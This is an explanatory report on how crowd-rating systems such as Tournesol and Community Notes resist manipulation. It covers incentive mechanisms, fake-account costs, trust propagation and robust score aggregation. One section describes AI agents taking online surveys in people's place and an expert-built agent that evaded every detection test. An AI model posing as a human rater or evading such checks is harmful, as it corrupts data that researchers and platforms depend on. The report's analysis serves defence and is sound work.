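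This is a strong reason not to add clever payments to a task that people would do honestly anyway. But the game made honesty unusually easy, because the players already knew which sweet they had. A flat fee gives a rater no reason to watch a 20-minute video before rating it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) also notes that Gao and colleagues told players the payoffs but did not point out the honest equilibrium, though someone running a real survey would want to.

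### Later mechanisms

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Many of them address unanimous lying. For example, a method Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 has each rater judge several items. In the simplest version, the platform measures how often two raters agree on the same item and subtracts how often their answers match on different items.

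In the example above, two honest raters would agree 70% of the time on the same video and 62.5% of the time, by chance, on different videos, so their score would be the difference, 7.5 points. Two raters who always say "good" would agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. A rater who always says "good" without watching the videos would also score zero against an honest rater.

Raters could still defeat this method, and be paid well without judging quality, by agreeing to base their answers on an easily spotted cue that differs between videos. If half the titles contain a question mark and everyone calls those videos bad and the rest good, raters agree on every video, but their answers for different videos match only half the time, so they score 50 points.

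Another method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks raters for their own judgment and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards judgments that are more common than the crowd predicted. Someone who dislikes a video will usually expect more people to dislike it than a fan of the video would, and so will expect "bad" to be more common than the crowd predicts. The platform doesn't need to know raters' expectations in advance, but the original version requires a large crowd. It also has equilibria in which raters answer dishonestly and earn at least as much as they would if everyone were honest.

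Most of these methods assume that raters' impressions are as simple as the answers they can give. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, let impressions vary continuously but still limited raters to two answers. Each rater then has to choose how good an item must be before calling it good. For several well-known methods, most of the equilibria in the simpler model disappeared, so an incentive that works in theory when impressions are only "good" or "bad" may fail for someone who finds a video slightly disappointing. Frongillo and colleagues also designed a more robust method that gives the platform some choice over where raters set that threshold.

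*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers rankings and comparisons, which are closer to what Tournesol collects. Chen and colleagues compare a rater with one randomly chosen peer. The rater's score is the number of pairs of items that the two put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A ranking of four videos contains six pairs, so if the two raters agree on five, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is a rater's best choice under several standard models of how opinions vary, if the peer is honest.

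They also prove a stronger result, but only for strategies that treat items the same way regardless of their labels. A group that agrees to put one particular video first breaks this condition, so the result gives no protection against such a campaign.

### What experiments show about incentives

Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet use these mechanisms in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. The main obstacle is complexity, since the incentive can't influence raters as the theory assumes if they don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

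Many experiments simply tell people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the payments. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it works surprisingly well. In one experiment, people who had to give away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% among people told that honesty would pay best. In a 2011 experiment by Shaw and colleagues, which is closer to rating videos, laypeople judged the quality of online content more accurately under the intimidation method than under a proper scoring rule.

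The statement that honesty pays best may be false, since it is true only if other people are honest and the mechanism's other assumptions hold. Regular raters may also stop believing it. Lehmann describes a study of voting on donations in which the method worked only on women and on people new to experiments.

A test of peer betting gives better evidence for the effect of incentives themselves. In peer betting, participants place bets whose value depends on other people's answers. Here they had to identify which of two boxes the experimenter had chosen, and could do extra unpaid work to see a marble drawn from it. The experimenters explained the rewards in full without hinting that honesty was best. The betting group did more of the extra work than people with no incentive, and people who were paid for the correct answer did even more than the betting group. Those who did the work were more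 accurate.

This last comparison suggests a simpler approach when the employer can check some answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a contract that pays a basic wage, plus a bonus for doing well on questions whose answers the employer already knows. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares such a bonus with pay that rises steadily with the quality of the checked work. In its model, quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss from imperfect monitoring to a quarter of its previous size when pay rises steadily, but only to slightly less than half with a single bonus.

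Questions with known answers help catch careless raters of factual claims. They are much less useful against strategic raters, who can answer honestly about everything except the one item they want to promote. Employers also have no known answers for which videos deserve to be recommended.

### The influence limiter

A platform can also reward good raters with influence instead of money. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes an algorithm that starts each rater with very little influence and increases it as their ratings improve the system's predictions of what someone else would think of an item.

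Suppose the system predicts a 50% chance that Alice will like a video, and a rater's positive judgment would raise this to 70%. If Alice later says she likes the video, the squared error of the prediction falls from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.3² = 0.09. If she dislikes it, the error rises by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.49. The influence limiter shrinks the change in the prediction until the possible increase in error is no greater than the rater's credit, which is their net contribution to past predictions plus a small starting allowance.

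A rater who starts with a credit of 0.01 can move the prediction only from 50% to about 51% with the first rating. If Alice likes the video, the rater's credit roughly doubles to 0.02, and it roughly doubles again with each similar success. After five successes it reaches about 0.25, enough to give the sixth rating its full effect. A rater who repeats what the system already predicts doesn't change the prediction and earns no credit, so the scheme discourages conformity as well as lying.

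The algorithm gives every rater a starting allowance of $c/n$ to limit the total damage from $n$ fake accounts to $c$. The allowance of 0.01 would limit 100 fake accounts to a total damage of 1, the error from one completely wrong prediction. With 10,000 fake accounts, the same limit requires an allowance of 0.0001, and an honest rater in the example would need 12 successes instead of 5 to gain full influence.

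Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. They also prove that any algorithm with the same protection must lose information on this order in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed person from a lucky guesser. Protection against an unlimited number of fake accounts would require discarding everything honest raters contributed.

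Probation could be a substantial burden on a small platform. Tournesol's raters had made an average of about 20 comparisons each by August 2023, so a probation of 12 ratings would cover most of what a typical person contributed. The probation would be even longer in practice because real raters are sometimes wrong.

The guarantee also has important gaps. It limits only an attacker's net damage over all items, so someone can gain credit by rating hundreds of harmless videos accurately and then use it to give a false rating to the one that matters. The algorithm measures only the immediate effect of each rating, although a false one may distort the results again when later ratings arrive. It also needs the target's own opinion as a standard, and Alice's opinion can settle whether she liked a video but not whether it should be recommended to everyone.

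*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses a related problem, in which people repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its proposed system limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, and the guarantee holds separately for every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible tastes. This separate guarantee is attractive for personal recommendations, but a public ranking has to combine the groups' tastes into one list.

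### Pay, reputation and volunteering

A platform that pays raters can choose them and assign them the difficult items that volunteers avoid. Most paid raters have little stake in how a particular item ranks, so their main fault is likely to be carelessness. Including items with known answers can help the platform detect it. The expense of paying raters limits how many items they can cover.

Volunteers cost less and may know more about the subjects they choose. They can also be very willing to contribute. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999 in which people left feedback more than half the time. But volunteers who care about a subject may also want one side to win an argument about it, and the platform can't require them to rate content that bores them.

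Reputation can motivate raters who aren't paid. Slashdot's karma gave users privileges, including the right to rate other people's comments. Community Notes gives its more successful writers extra opportunities to write. When enough people request a note on a post, X notifies contributors with high "writing impact", according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). But a reputation based on agreement rewards conformity, just as payment for agreement does. A reputation based on improving predictions, as in the influence limiter, avoids this problem but needs someone to supply the eventual verdict.

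### Community Notes' shrinking pool of volunteers

Enrolment figures overstate participation in Community Notes. About 1.3 million people had enrolled by November 2025, but ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years.

Many Community Notes authors stop writing. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that 46% of those who wrote notes in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, and 29% two years later, though new authors had more than replaced those who left. More recently, the news site Indicator (2025) reported 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and 8.4% fewer monthly active authors, which means the average active author wrote about a fifth less.

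One likely reason authors stop writing notes is that most of their notes are never published. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), and authors whose notes are never published are less likely to continue. A shortage of raters can therefore reduce the number of authors. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which thousands of notes had received no ratings. The publication rate for English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, although the rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

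X's chatbot, Grok, may also be drawing people away, since users can ask it about a post and get an immediate answer. Indicator reports that Zhou and Hou projected earlier trends forward and found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projections after Grok's launch. Their baseline covered only three months, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

Since September 2025, accounts run by AI have also written notes, which partly hides the loss of human authors but does not solve the shortage of raters. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI-written notes go through the same human rating process as other notes. Each additional note therefore competes for the same volunteers' attention. Using AI to rate notes as well would ease the shortage, but the ratings would no longer show what people thought.

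X could try to keep existing volunteers or recruit new ones. On Wikipedia, recruitment seems to matter more. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) studied 14 highly active language editions and found that the number of administrators had fallen mainly because too few new ones joined, while departures stayed fairly steady. But Community Notes authors have become less likely to stay, so if X relied on recruitment alone, it would have to recruit more and more people to replace those who leave.

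A smaller pool of honest raters is also easier to manipulate. With a simple average, losing half the honest raters halves the number of fake ratings needed to shift a score by a given amount. Community Notes uses a more complex formula, but having fewer honest raters helps an attacker there too. The remaining raters may also be less representative if people with only a mild interest in politics lose patience first.

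## Fake accounts and the right to vote

Someone who wants to outvote a shrinking pool of honest raters can recruit allies or create fake accounts. The second method is called a Sybil attack. Platforms try to prevent it by making extra accounts harder to get, or to limit its effect by giving less weight to ratings from suspicious accounts.

### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about networks of computers that check each other's work, but most of its argument also applies to raters. A website sees only messages from accounts, not the people behind them. If no trusted authority certifies identities, the website can test accounts itself or rely on accounts it has already accepted to vouch for others.

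A website can verify that two accounts have different owners only by having them do something that one owner couldn't do alone. For example, it could make every account solve a puzzle at the same moment. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest computer used by an honest person, so an attacker with 1,000 times that computer's power can pass for 1,000 people. If the website tests accounts at different times, an attacker can create any number of them by reusing one computer.

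Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers has similar weaknesses. If a website admits anyone with ten vouches, an attacker who controls ten accounts can vouch for any number of fake accounts. An attacker who starts with no accounts can also get in if members test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members, the attacker can approach 100 separate groups of ten, using a different name for each group, and end up with 100 accounts.

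Douceur concluded that large networks can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks without a trusted authority. Defences can still make fake accounts harder to create or limit the harm they do. People can also meet face to face, and Douceur noted that schemes for establishing human identity online generally depend on some contact in the physical world.

### What each check costs an attacker, and whom it excludes

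Charging for accounts is the simplest deterrent. At $1 each, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $10,000, which many companies could afford, and the fee would put off volunteers who earn nothing from rating. A platform can instead require computing work, storage space or a financial stake. Hoang and colleagues rejected these methods for Tournesol because they favour the rich and a very rich attacker could still get through.

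Many platforms text a code to a phone number instead. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked the daily prices of services that get around this check across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 cents for a Facebook account, 10 cents for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At 10 cents each, verifying 10,000 accounts costs $1,000. Jon Roozenbeek, who worked on the research, told The Star (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025) that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

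The average price of a fake account was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The University of Cambridge, where researchers built the price index, attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

Attackers can also use one SIM card for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this with older prices for Google accounts, assuming five accounts per card. A 14-cent card then costs 2.8 cents per account, and an email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) add about 0.6 cents. The total is 3.4 cents, compared with 14.6 cents for an account verified with a purchased code. A platform could remove this saving by allowing only one account per number, but that would exclude people who share a phone.

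Checking identity documents makes it much harder to open accounts for invented people. It also excludes anyone without documents, and may deter people who would criticise a government or an employer only anonymously. An attacker can still buy or rent accounts that real people have opened, so an identity check is better evidence of who opened an account than of who is using it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

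Proof of personhood would give each person exactly one credential, however rich they are. Hoang and colleagues consider this more democratic than charging for accounts. The hard part is making sure nobody enrols twice, and people who can't or won't be checked lose their vote. An attacker would have to pay people to lend their credentials, which could be cheap where wages are low.

Tournesol relies partly on institutions that have already checked who their members are. It trusts email addresses from domains such as epfl.ch (a Swiss university) and who.int (the World Health Organization), but not from gmail.com, where anyone can open several accounts. An outsider would need to hack a trusted account or find a willing insider. This is harder to get around than a 10-cent phone check, but it excludes most of the world's population.

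Tournesol's managers choose the trusted domains by hand and publish the list. Hoang and colleagues leave open how contributors could choose the domains together without letting attackers in. So although anyone can join Tournesol, its security depends on a central authority, as Douceur's argument would predict. It also depends on institutions that may not know this. If a university began offering its graduates unlimited email aliases, one graduate could open any number of trusted accounts.

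Vouching can admit people who lack the right email address. Some open-source software projects now use it to keep out worthless AI-generated code. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a system in which people can submit changes only if existing contributors have vouched for them. An attacker has to deceive or bribe a member to get in, and newcomers who know no members are left out.

The difficulty is stopping one bad member from admitting thousands of fake accounts. SumUp, an earlier system described in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), did this by limiting how many votes could pass along each link in a network of trust. If a group of fake accounts had only three links to honest members, and each link could carry one vote, only three of its votes would count. Tournesol's method instead limits how much trust each person can pass on.

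### How LipschiTrust calculates trust

Tournesol's algorithm, LipschiTrust, gives every rater a trust score between 0 and 1. It adapts EigenTrust, an earlier algorithm that spreads trust through a network much as Google's PageRank spreads importance between web pages. The calculation has four steps.

1. Raters with a trusted email address start at 0.8, and everyone else starts at 0.
2. Raters can vouch that someone else is a human who uses only one active Tournesol account. Each rater's trust is divided equally among the people they vouch for and an imaginary "sink", which counts as five people. The sink's share disappears.
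3. Each person receives 80% of the share that their voucher's trust provides. This is added to their starting trust.
4. Any total above 1 is cut to 1.

The algorithm repeats the last three steps until the scores settle. In symbols, the final trust of rater $m$ is

$$t_m = \min\left\{p_m + 0.8\sum_{n \to m}\frac{t_n}{k_n+5},\; 1\right\}$$

where $p_m$ is the starting trust, the sum covers everyone who vouches for $m$, and $k_n$ is the number of people for whom rater $n$ vouches. The possible error shrinks by a fifth with every repetition. With 7,000 raters, 123 repetitions are enough to bring the total error below one hundred-millionth.

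If a rater with a trust of 0.8 vouches for one person, that person receives 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.11. The table shows the results when the same rater vouches for more people.

| People vouched for | Trust each receives | Total passed on | Trust each would receive without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.320 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.512 | 0.032 |

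With the sink, vouching for a second person reduces the first person's share by only about a seventh. Without it, the share would halve, so raters might hesitate to vouch for anyone else. The sink also makes it necessary for a newcomer to have several supporters. Eight raters, each with a trust of 0.8 and vouching for nobody else, would give a Gmail user a trust of 0.85, slightly more than a university address provides. A vouch from just one of these raters would give 0.11, and if the newcomer then vouched for a friend, the friend would get only about 0.014.

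An account has positive trust only if a chain of vouches connects it to someone with a trusted email address. Ten thousand Gmail accounts that vouch only for each other therefore all have zero trust. Vouching also can't reduce anyone's trust, so attackers can't use it to silence honest raters. The open-source system that Willison describes does let projects "denounce" people, which helps remove known troublemakers but could be abused.

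### The limit on one rater's vouches

Hoang and colleagues prove a limit on how much any rater can change other people's trust. Let $t_m$ be the trust of rater $m$, and let $t_m^{-n}$ be what it would be if rater $n$ vouched for nobody. Then

$$\sum_m \left|t_m - t_m^{-n}\right| \le \frac{0.8}{1-0.8}\,t_n^{-n} = 4\,t_n^{-n}.$$

A rater's vouches can change total trust by at most four times that rater's own trust. The people a rater vouches for receive at most 80% of the rater's trust between them, the people they vouch for receive at most 80% of that, and so on, and 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. Since nobody's trust exceeds 1, no rater can add more than four units of trust this way.

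An attacker can come close to the limit. Suppose a rater with a trust of 0.8 vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, and each of these vouches for the other 999. Together the fakes have about 3.1 units of trust, just below the limit of 3.2. That is almost four times the original rater's influence, but each fake has a trust of only 0.003, and adding another million fakes would gain the attacker almost nothing.

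The theorem does not cover trust that comes from email addresses. An attacker who gained control of a trusted domain's email server could create 100 addresses with a trust of 0.8 each, 80 units in total, without any vouches. Choosing the domains carefully is therefore at least as important as the algorithm. An attacker also benefits from spreading the attack over several real people, because the limit for ten corrupt raters is ten times the limit for one.

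### Votes for untrusted accounts

Giving untrusted accounts no vote would have been the safest choice, but it would have excluded most newcomers. Tournesol instead lets them vote and limits their combined extra weight on each video. It adds up the trust of everyone who has judged the video, and sets the cap at

$$C = 2 + 0.1\,T$$

where $T$ is the total trust. It then looks for a minimum voting right, up to 1, that uses up the cap. Anyone whose trust is below this minimum gets the minimum, and everyone else keeps a voting right equal to their trust. Raters who keep their judgment of a video private have half as much weight, and half as much of their trust counts towards the total.

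If 30 raters with a trust of 1 have publicly judged a video, the cap is 2 + 3 = 5. If 10,000 fake accounts with no trust also judge it, each gets a voting right of 0.0005, and together they hold 5 of the 35 units of voting right, or about 14%. The attacker wasted most of the effort, because five fake accounts with a voting right of 1 each would have had the same combined weight.

Honest newcomers share the cap with the fake accounts. If five honest newcomers had judged the video before the attack, each would have started with a full vote, which the attack would cut to about one two-thousandth. The attack wouldn't take over the score, but it would leave honest people without a trusted address or a vouch with almost no influence on it.

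The cap protects a video much less when it has few trusted raters. If two people with a trust of 0.8 have judged it, their total is 1.6 and the cap is 2.16. Three fake accounts then get 0.72 each and outweigh both of them. Email addresses for the three accounts would cost 1.5 cents at the prices in *Identity Amortization*. Untrusted accounts can hold a majority whenever the total trust on a video is below about 2.2 units. This is probably true of many Tournesol videos, since the average video had only about ten comparisons in August 2023. How far such a majority can move the score also depends on how Tournesol combines the weighted judgments.

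Hoang and colleagues could make the cap stricter by lowering the allowance of 2, but newcomers' judgments would then carry less weight on videos that no one else had judged. The generous allowance is defensible for a young platform that needs volunteers, but it would be harder to justify on a platform the size of YouTube, where attackers would have more to gain from each obscure video.

### AI models that answer in people's place

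All these defences assume that the person who passes a check also does the rating. Survey researchers have made a similar assumption, that a coherent answer came from a human. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI survey-taker and argued that researchers can no longer assume this (abstract reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

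Knowing that AI agents can complete surveys isn't enough to establish how many do. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. Five tests flagged many agents but very few people. One of these used Google's reCAPTCHA, and the others checked for unnatural typing, answers that would require superhuman abilities, and obedience to hidden instructions that only a machine would read.

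Zhang and colleagues then gave the survey to between 76 and 205 people on each of seven platforms and counted how many failed at least one of the five tests.

| Where respondents came from | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

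The figure for Prolific did not differ significantly from that for people tested in person. Some people online may have failed because they pasted text or looked up answers, so the table doesn't directly measure the share of AI agents. On Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, suspicious answers were common enough to change a result. Respondents there rated the ethics of using AI in surveys at 2.33 on average, but this fell to 1.22 when Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test.

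Most of the agents that experts built to evade detection failed. One expert, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught, although it made no attempt to fool reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That loss would deter someone who only wanted the payment, but a campaign might be willing to spend $623 on 100 false ratings.

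Other researchers found fewer agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked non-human, compared with 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that old-fashioned scripted bots probably wrote them. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders check its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that the warnings about AI confuse several distinct risks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ranking of platforms, which suggests that the large difference between them is real, even though the exact rates are disputed.

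### Real people who ask a chatbot

A verified person can also pass the question to a chatbot. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed a total of 250 people and found signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". In that study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is only indirect evidence of chatbot use, because people can copy text for other reasons.

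The best evidence of how often crowd workers use AI comes from their chat records. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 tasks they had submitted. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, but they had used it on only 1% of the submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

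More than half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers. A similar share involved subjective answers, such as opinions or evaluations. Nearly all the AI-assisted submissions were paid. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed that the instructions prohibited AI for 60 of the submissions with a payment decision, and all 60 were paid.

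Tournesol raters give most of their answers by moving a slider. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, typing was the best clue, and a test of how respondents used a slider was not among the five that worked. So a Tournesol rater who asked a chatbot which video was better would probably go undetected and keep their full voting right.

Identity checks are still partly effective. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. LipschiTrust's limits also apply whether a person or a machine controls the fake accounts. Vouching may be more vulnerable, because an AI agent that is pleasant to talk to could earn vouches if members vouch for people they know only from online conversations.

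When raters delegate to chatbots, their errors also become less independent. If a tenth of a video's raters copy the same chatbot, and it overrates the video by two points, the average rises by 0.2 points however many raters there are, even though no one has lied or opened a second account.

Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and that excluding these workers would have cut the overall rate of such submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. They therefore recommend judging workers on their record across many tasks. Tournesol would need a separate system for this, because LipschiTrust calculates trust only from email addresses and vouches. Discouraging the use of AI may not be enough, because Xu and Malkin's countermeasures reduced it but did not necessarily improve the data.

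### AI note writers and human raters

Community Notes lets AI accounts write notes, but only people rate them. The AI accounts join through a separate route and can be identified in the public data. The R Street Institute found that in their first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

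Raters liked the AI notes more than the human ones. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes publicly, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones. The AI accounts may have chosen easier posts, and they could write only about posts they classified as misleading, but they did better within every main topic. X showed 15.8% of the AI notes about politics and 5.7% of the human ones.

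The AI notes also took less of volunteers' time, with 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for each human one. If X had to choose which notes to show raters, these figures would be a reason to favour the better AI accounts.

Keeping AI out of rating notes seems more important than keeping it out of writing them, because a false rating can help put a bad note in front of the public, while a bad AI note wastes raters' time. Human raters most often criticised AI notes as unnecessary, and for two of the 24 accounts, fewer than half of the notes that reached a verdict were rated helpful.

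## Combining judgments so that one rater cannot move the score far

How far one rater can move a score depends on both their voting right, which sets the weight of their judgment, and how the platform combines judgments. Averaging gives an extreme rater too much power. The usual remedy is the median, the middle score when all are sorted, but it works badly for items that have few ratings or that divide raters.

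### A median with a pull towards zero

Suppose five raters give a video scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, on an open-ended scale where an unrated video scores 0. A sixth rater then gives it −10. The table compares the mean, the median and the quadratically regularised median, which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues devised in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2024). In this example, the regularised median limits each rater's influence to 0.1.

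| Scores | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five honest raters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same five, plus −10 | −0.83 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 50 raters at 2 and 50 at −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same 100, plus −10 | −0.10 | −2.00 | −0.10 |
| One rater at −10 and nobody else | −10.00 | −10.00 | −0.10 |

The sixth rater lowers the ordinary median by only 0.05. But one extra rater moves the divided video's median from 0 to −2, and when a video has only one rater, the median is whatever score that rater gives.

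The regularised median of the scores $\theta_n$ is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|.$$

The sum alone is smallest at the ordinary median. The squared term penalizes scores far from zero, and a smaller $L$ makes the penalty stronger. Each rater acts like a force of 1 pulling the score towards their own, however far away it is, and the penalty acts like a spring pulling the score back towards zero with a force of $z/L$. With $L$ at 0.1, the five honest raters all pull upwards and the score settles at 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. When the sixth rater pulls downwards, it settles at 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4.

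Adding a rater with a voting right of $w$ changes the total force on the score by at most $w$. The spring's force changes by $1/L$ for every unit the score moves, so the score can move by at most $L \times w$. Tournesol sets $L$ to 0.1, so a rater with a full voting right of 1 can move a video's score by at most 0.1, whatever they or anyone else reports. This is bounded influence, which the technical papers call Lipschitz resilience. The limit applies to each rater, not to groups, so 20 colluding raters with full voting rights could move a score by up to 2.

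### What the limit costs

The scores of videos with few votes stay near zero, however good the videos are. Three raters with full voting rights can raise a video's score to 0.3 at most, even if all three think it deserves 5. Tournesol converts each score $x$ to a displayed score of $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which lies between −100 and 100, so 0.3 appears as 29. It recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20.

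| L | Highest displayed score with three raters | Raters needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 2 |

Hoang and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise. They feared that with 0.05 only videos with very many raters could earn a noteworthy score, and that with 0.2 three people could push a video above 40.

This setting works well with Tournesol's cap on untrusted accounts. If no trusted rater has judged a video, the untrusted accounts share a total voting right of at most 2, so they can raise its score to 0.2. This is displayed as 19.6, just too low for a recommendation. But one accomplice with a university email address, which gives a trust of 0.8, would raise the displayed score to about 28.

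These figures are for the regularised median, which Tournesol used at first. By 2024 it had switched to a regularised 20% quantile, which aims for the score that a fifth of raters fall below. Hoang and colleagues wanted to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the community loves and half hates. To achieve this, a downward pull has to be four times as strong as an upward one. (Their printed formula has the two strengths the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

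The limit of 0.1 still holds, but a supporter can now raise a score by only 0.025, while an opponent can lower it by 0.1. Three opponents can outweigh ten supporters. This makes it harder to promote a bad video but easier to push down the score of a good one, which is a serious drawback if a small, organised group wants to suppress criticism.

### From comparisons to one rater's scores

Tournesol's raters compare videos instead of scoring them, so Tournesol first has to turn each person's comparisons into scores. It does this with the generalised Bradley-Terry model. Bradley and Terry's original 1952 model uses only which of two items a person prefers, while the generalised version also uses how strongly they prefer it.

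Let $r$ be a rater's answer when comparing videos $a$ and $b$, from −1 if $b$ is much better to 1 if $a$ is much better. The model assumes that the rater has a hidden score for each video, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and that the probability of each answer is proportional to

$$f(r)\, e^{r(\theta_a - \theta_b)}.$$

Here $f$ describes how the rater would answer if the two videos were equally good. Tournesol assumes that every position of the slider would then be equally likely. As the gap between the hidden scores grows, strong answers in favour of the better video become more likely. Writing $\theta_{ab}$ for $\theta_a - \theta_b$, Tournesol chooses the scores that minimise

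$$0.01\sum_a \theta_a^2 + \sum_{(a,b,r)} \left[\ln\frac{\sinh \theta_{ab}}{\theta_{ab}} - r\,\theta_{ab}\right].$$

The terms in brackets penalise scores that fit the rater's answers badly, and the squared terms pull every score towards zero. If a rater makes only one comparison and moves the slider halfway towards $a$, the two videos get scores of about 0.86 and −0.86. If they move it all the way, the scores are 5 and −5. Without the squared terms, this extreme answer would drive the two scores apart without limit.

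Raters have full control over their own comparisons, so this step doesn't need to guard against malice, but it should still limit the effect of accidental errors. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that one comparison can change a rater's scores by only a limited amount if the slider has minimum and maximum values.

### Praise should never lower a score

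A scoring method is monotone if judging an item more favourably never lowers its score. The generalised Bradley-Terry model is monotone, but the formula behind Community Notes and many methods that learn from comparisons are not.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that a method can easily lower the score of the item a rater prefers. In a version of their example, a model gives videos one point for each minute of mathematics. Video A has one minute and video B has two. A rater prefers A, so training reduces the value of a minute, say to half a point. This narrows B's lead, as it should, but also lowers A's score from 1 to 0.5. A now ranks below a history video with a score of 0.8, which the rater never judged.

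Someone who sees this happen may reasonably stop rating, withdraw honest judgments or start answering tactically. The failure also occurs in language models. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to prefer one response over another can make it less likely to produce the preferred response. They prove that common training methods still have a weaker property, local pairwise monotonicity, which roughly means that a small update in favour of a response improves its position relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. This property is of limited use in a recommender, where a video competes with every other video and not just the one in the comparison.

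The generalised Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by scoring each video separately, but it then gives a score of 0 to every video that a rater hasn't compared. Fageot and colleagues prove that a model can generalise and still be monotone if it adds a shared score for each YouTube channel to a separate adjustment for each video. The same holds for any other division into categories that don't overlap. In simulations with 20 items, this model needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy. When they described items with random numerical features, monotonicity often failed, especially with many items and few features.

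Shared channel scores would be useful to Tournesol, but a false judgment of one video would then affect the rater's scores for the channel's other videos. Monotonicity ensures that the false judgment moves the video's score in the direction the attacker chose, so it makes a system more predictable but not more secure.

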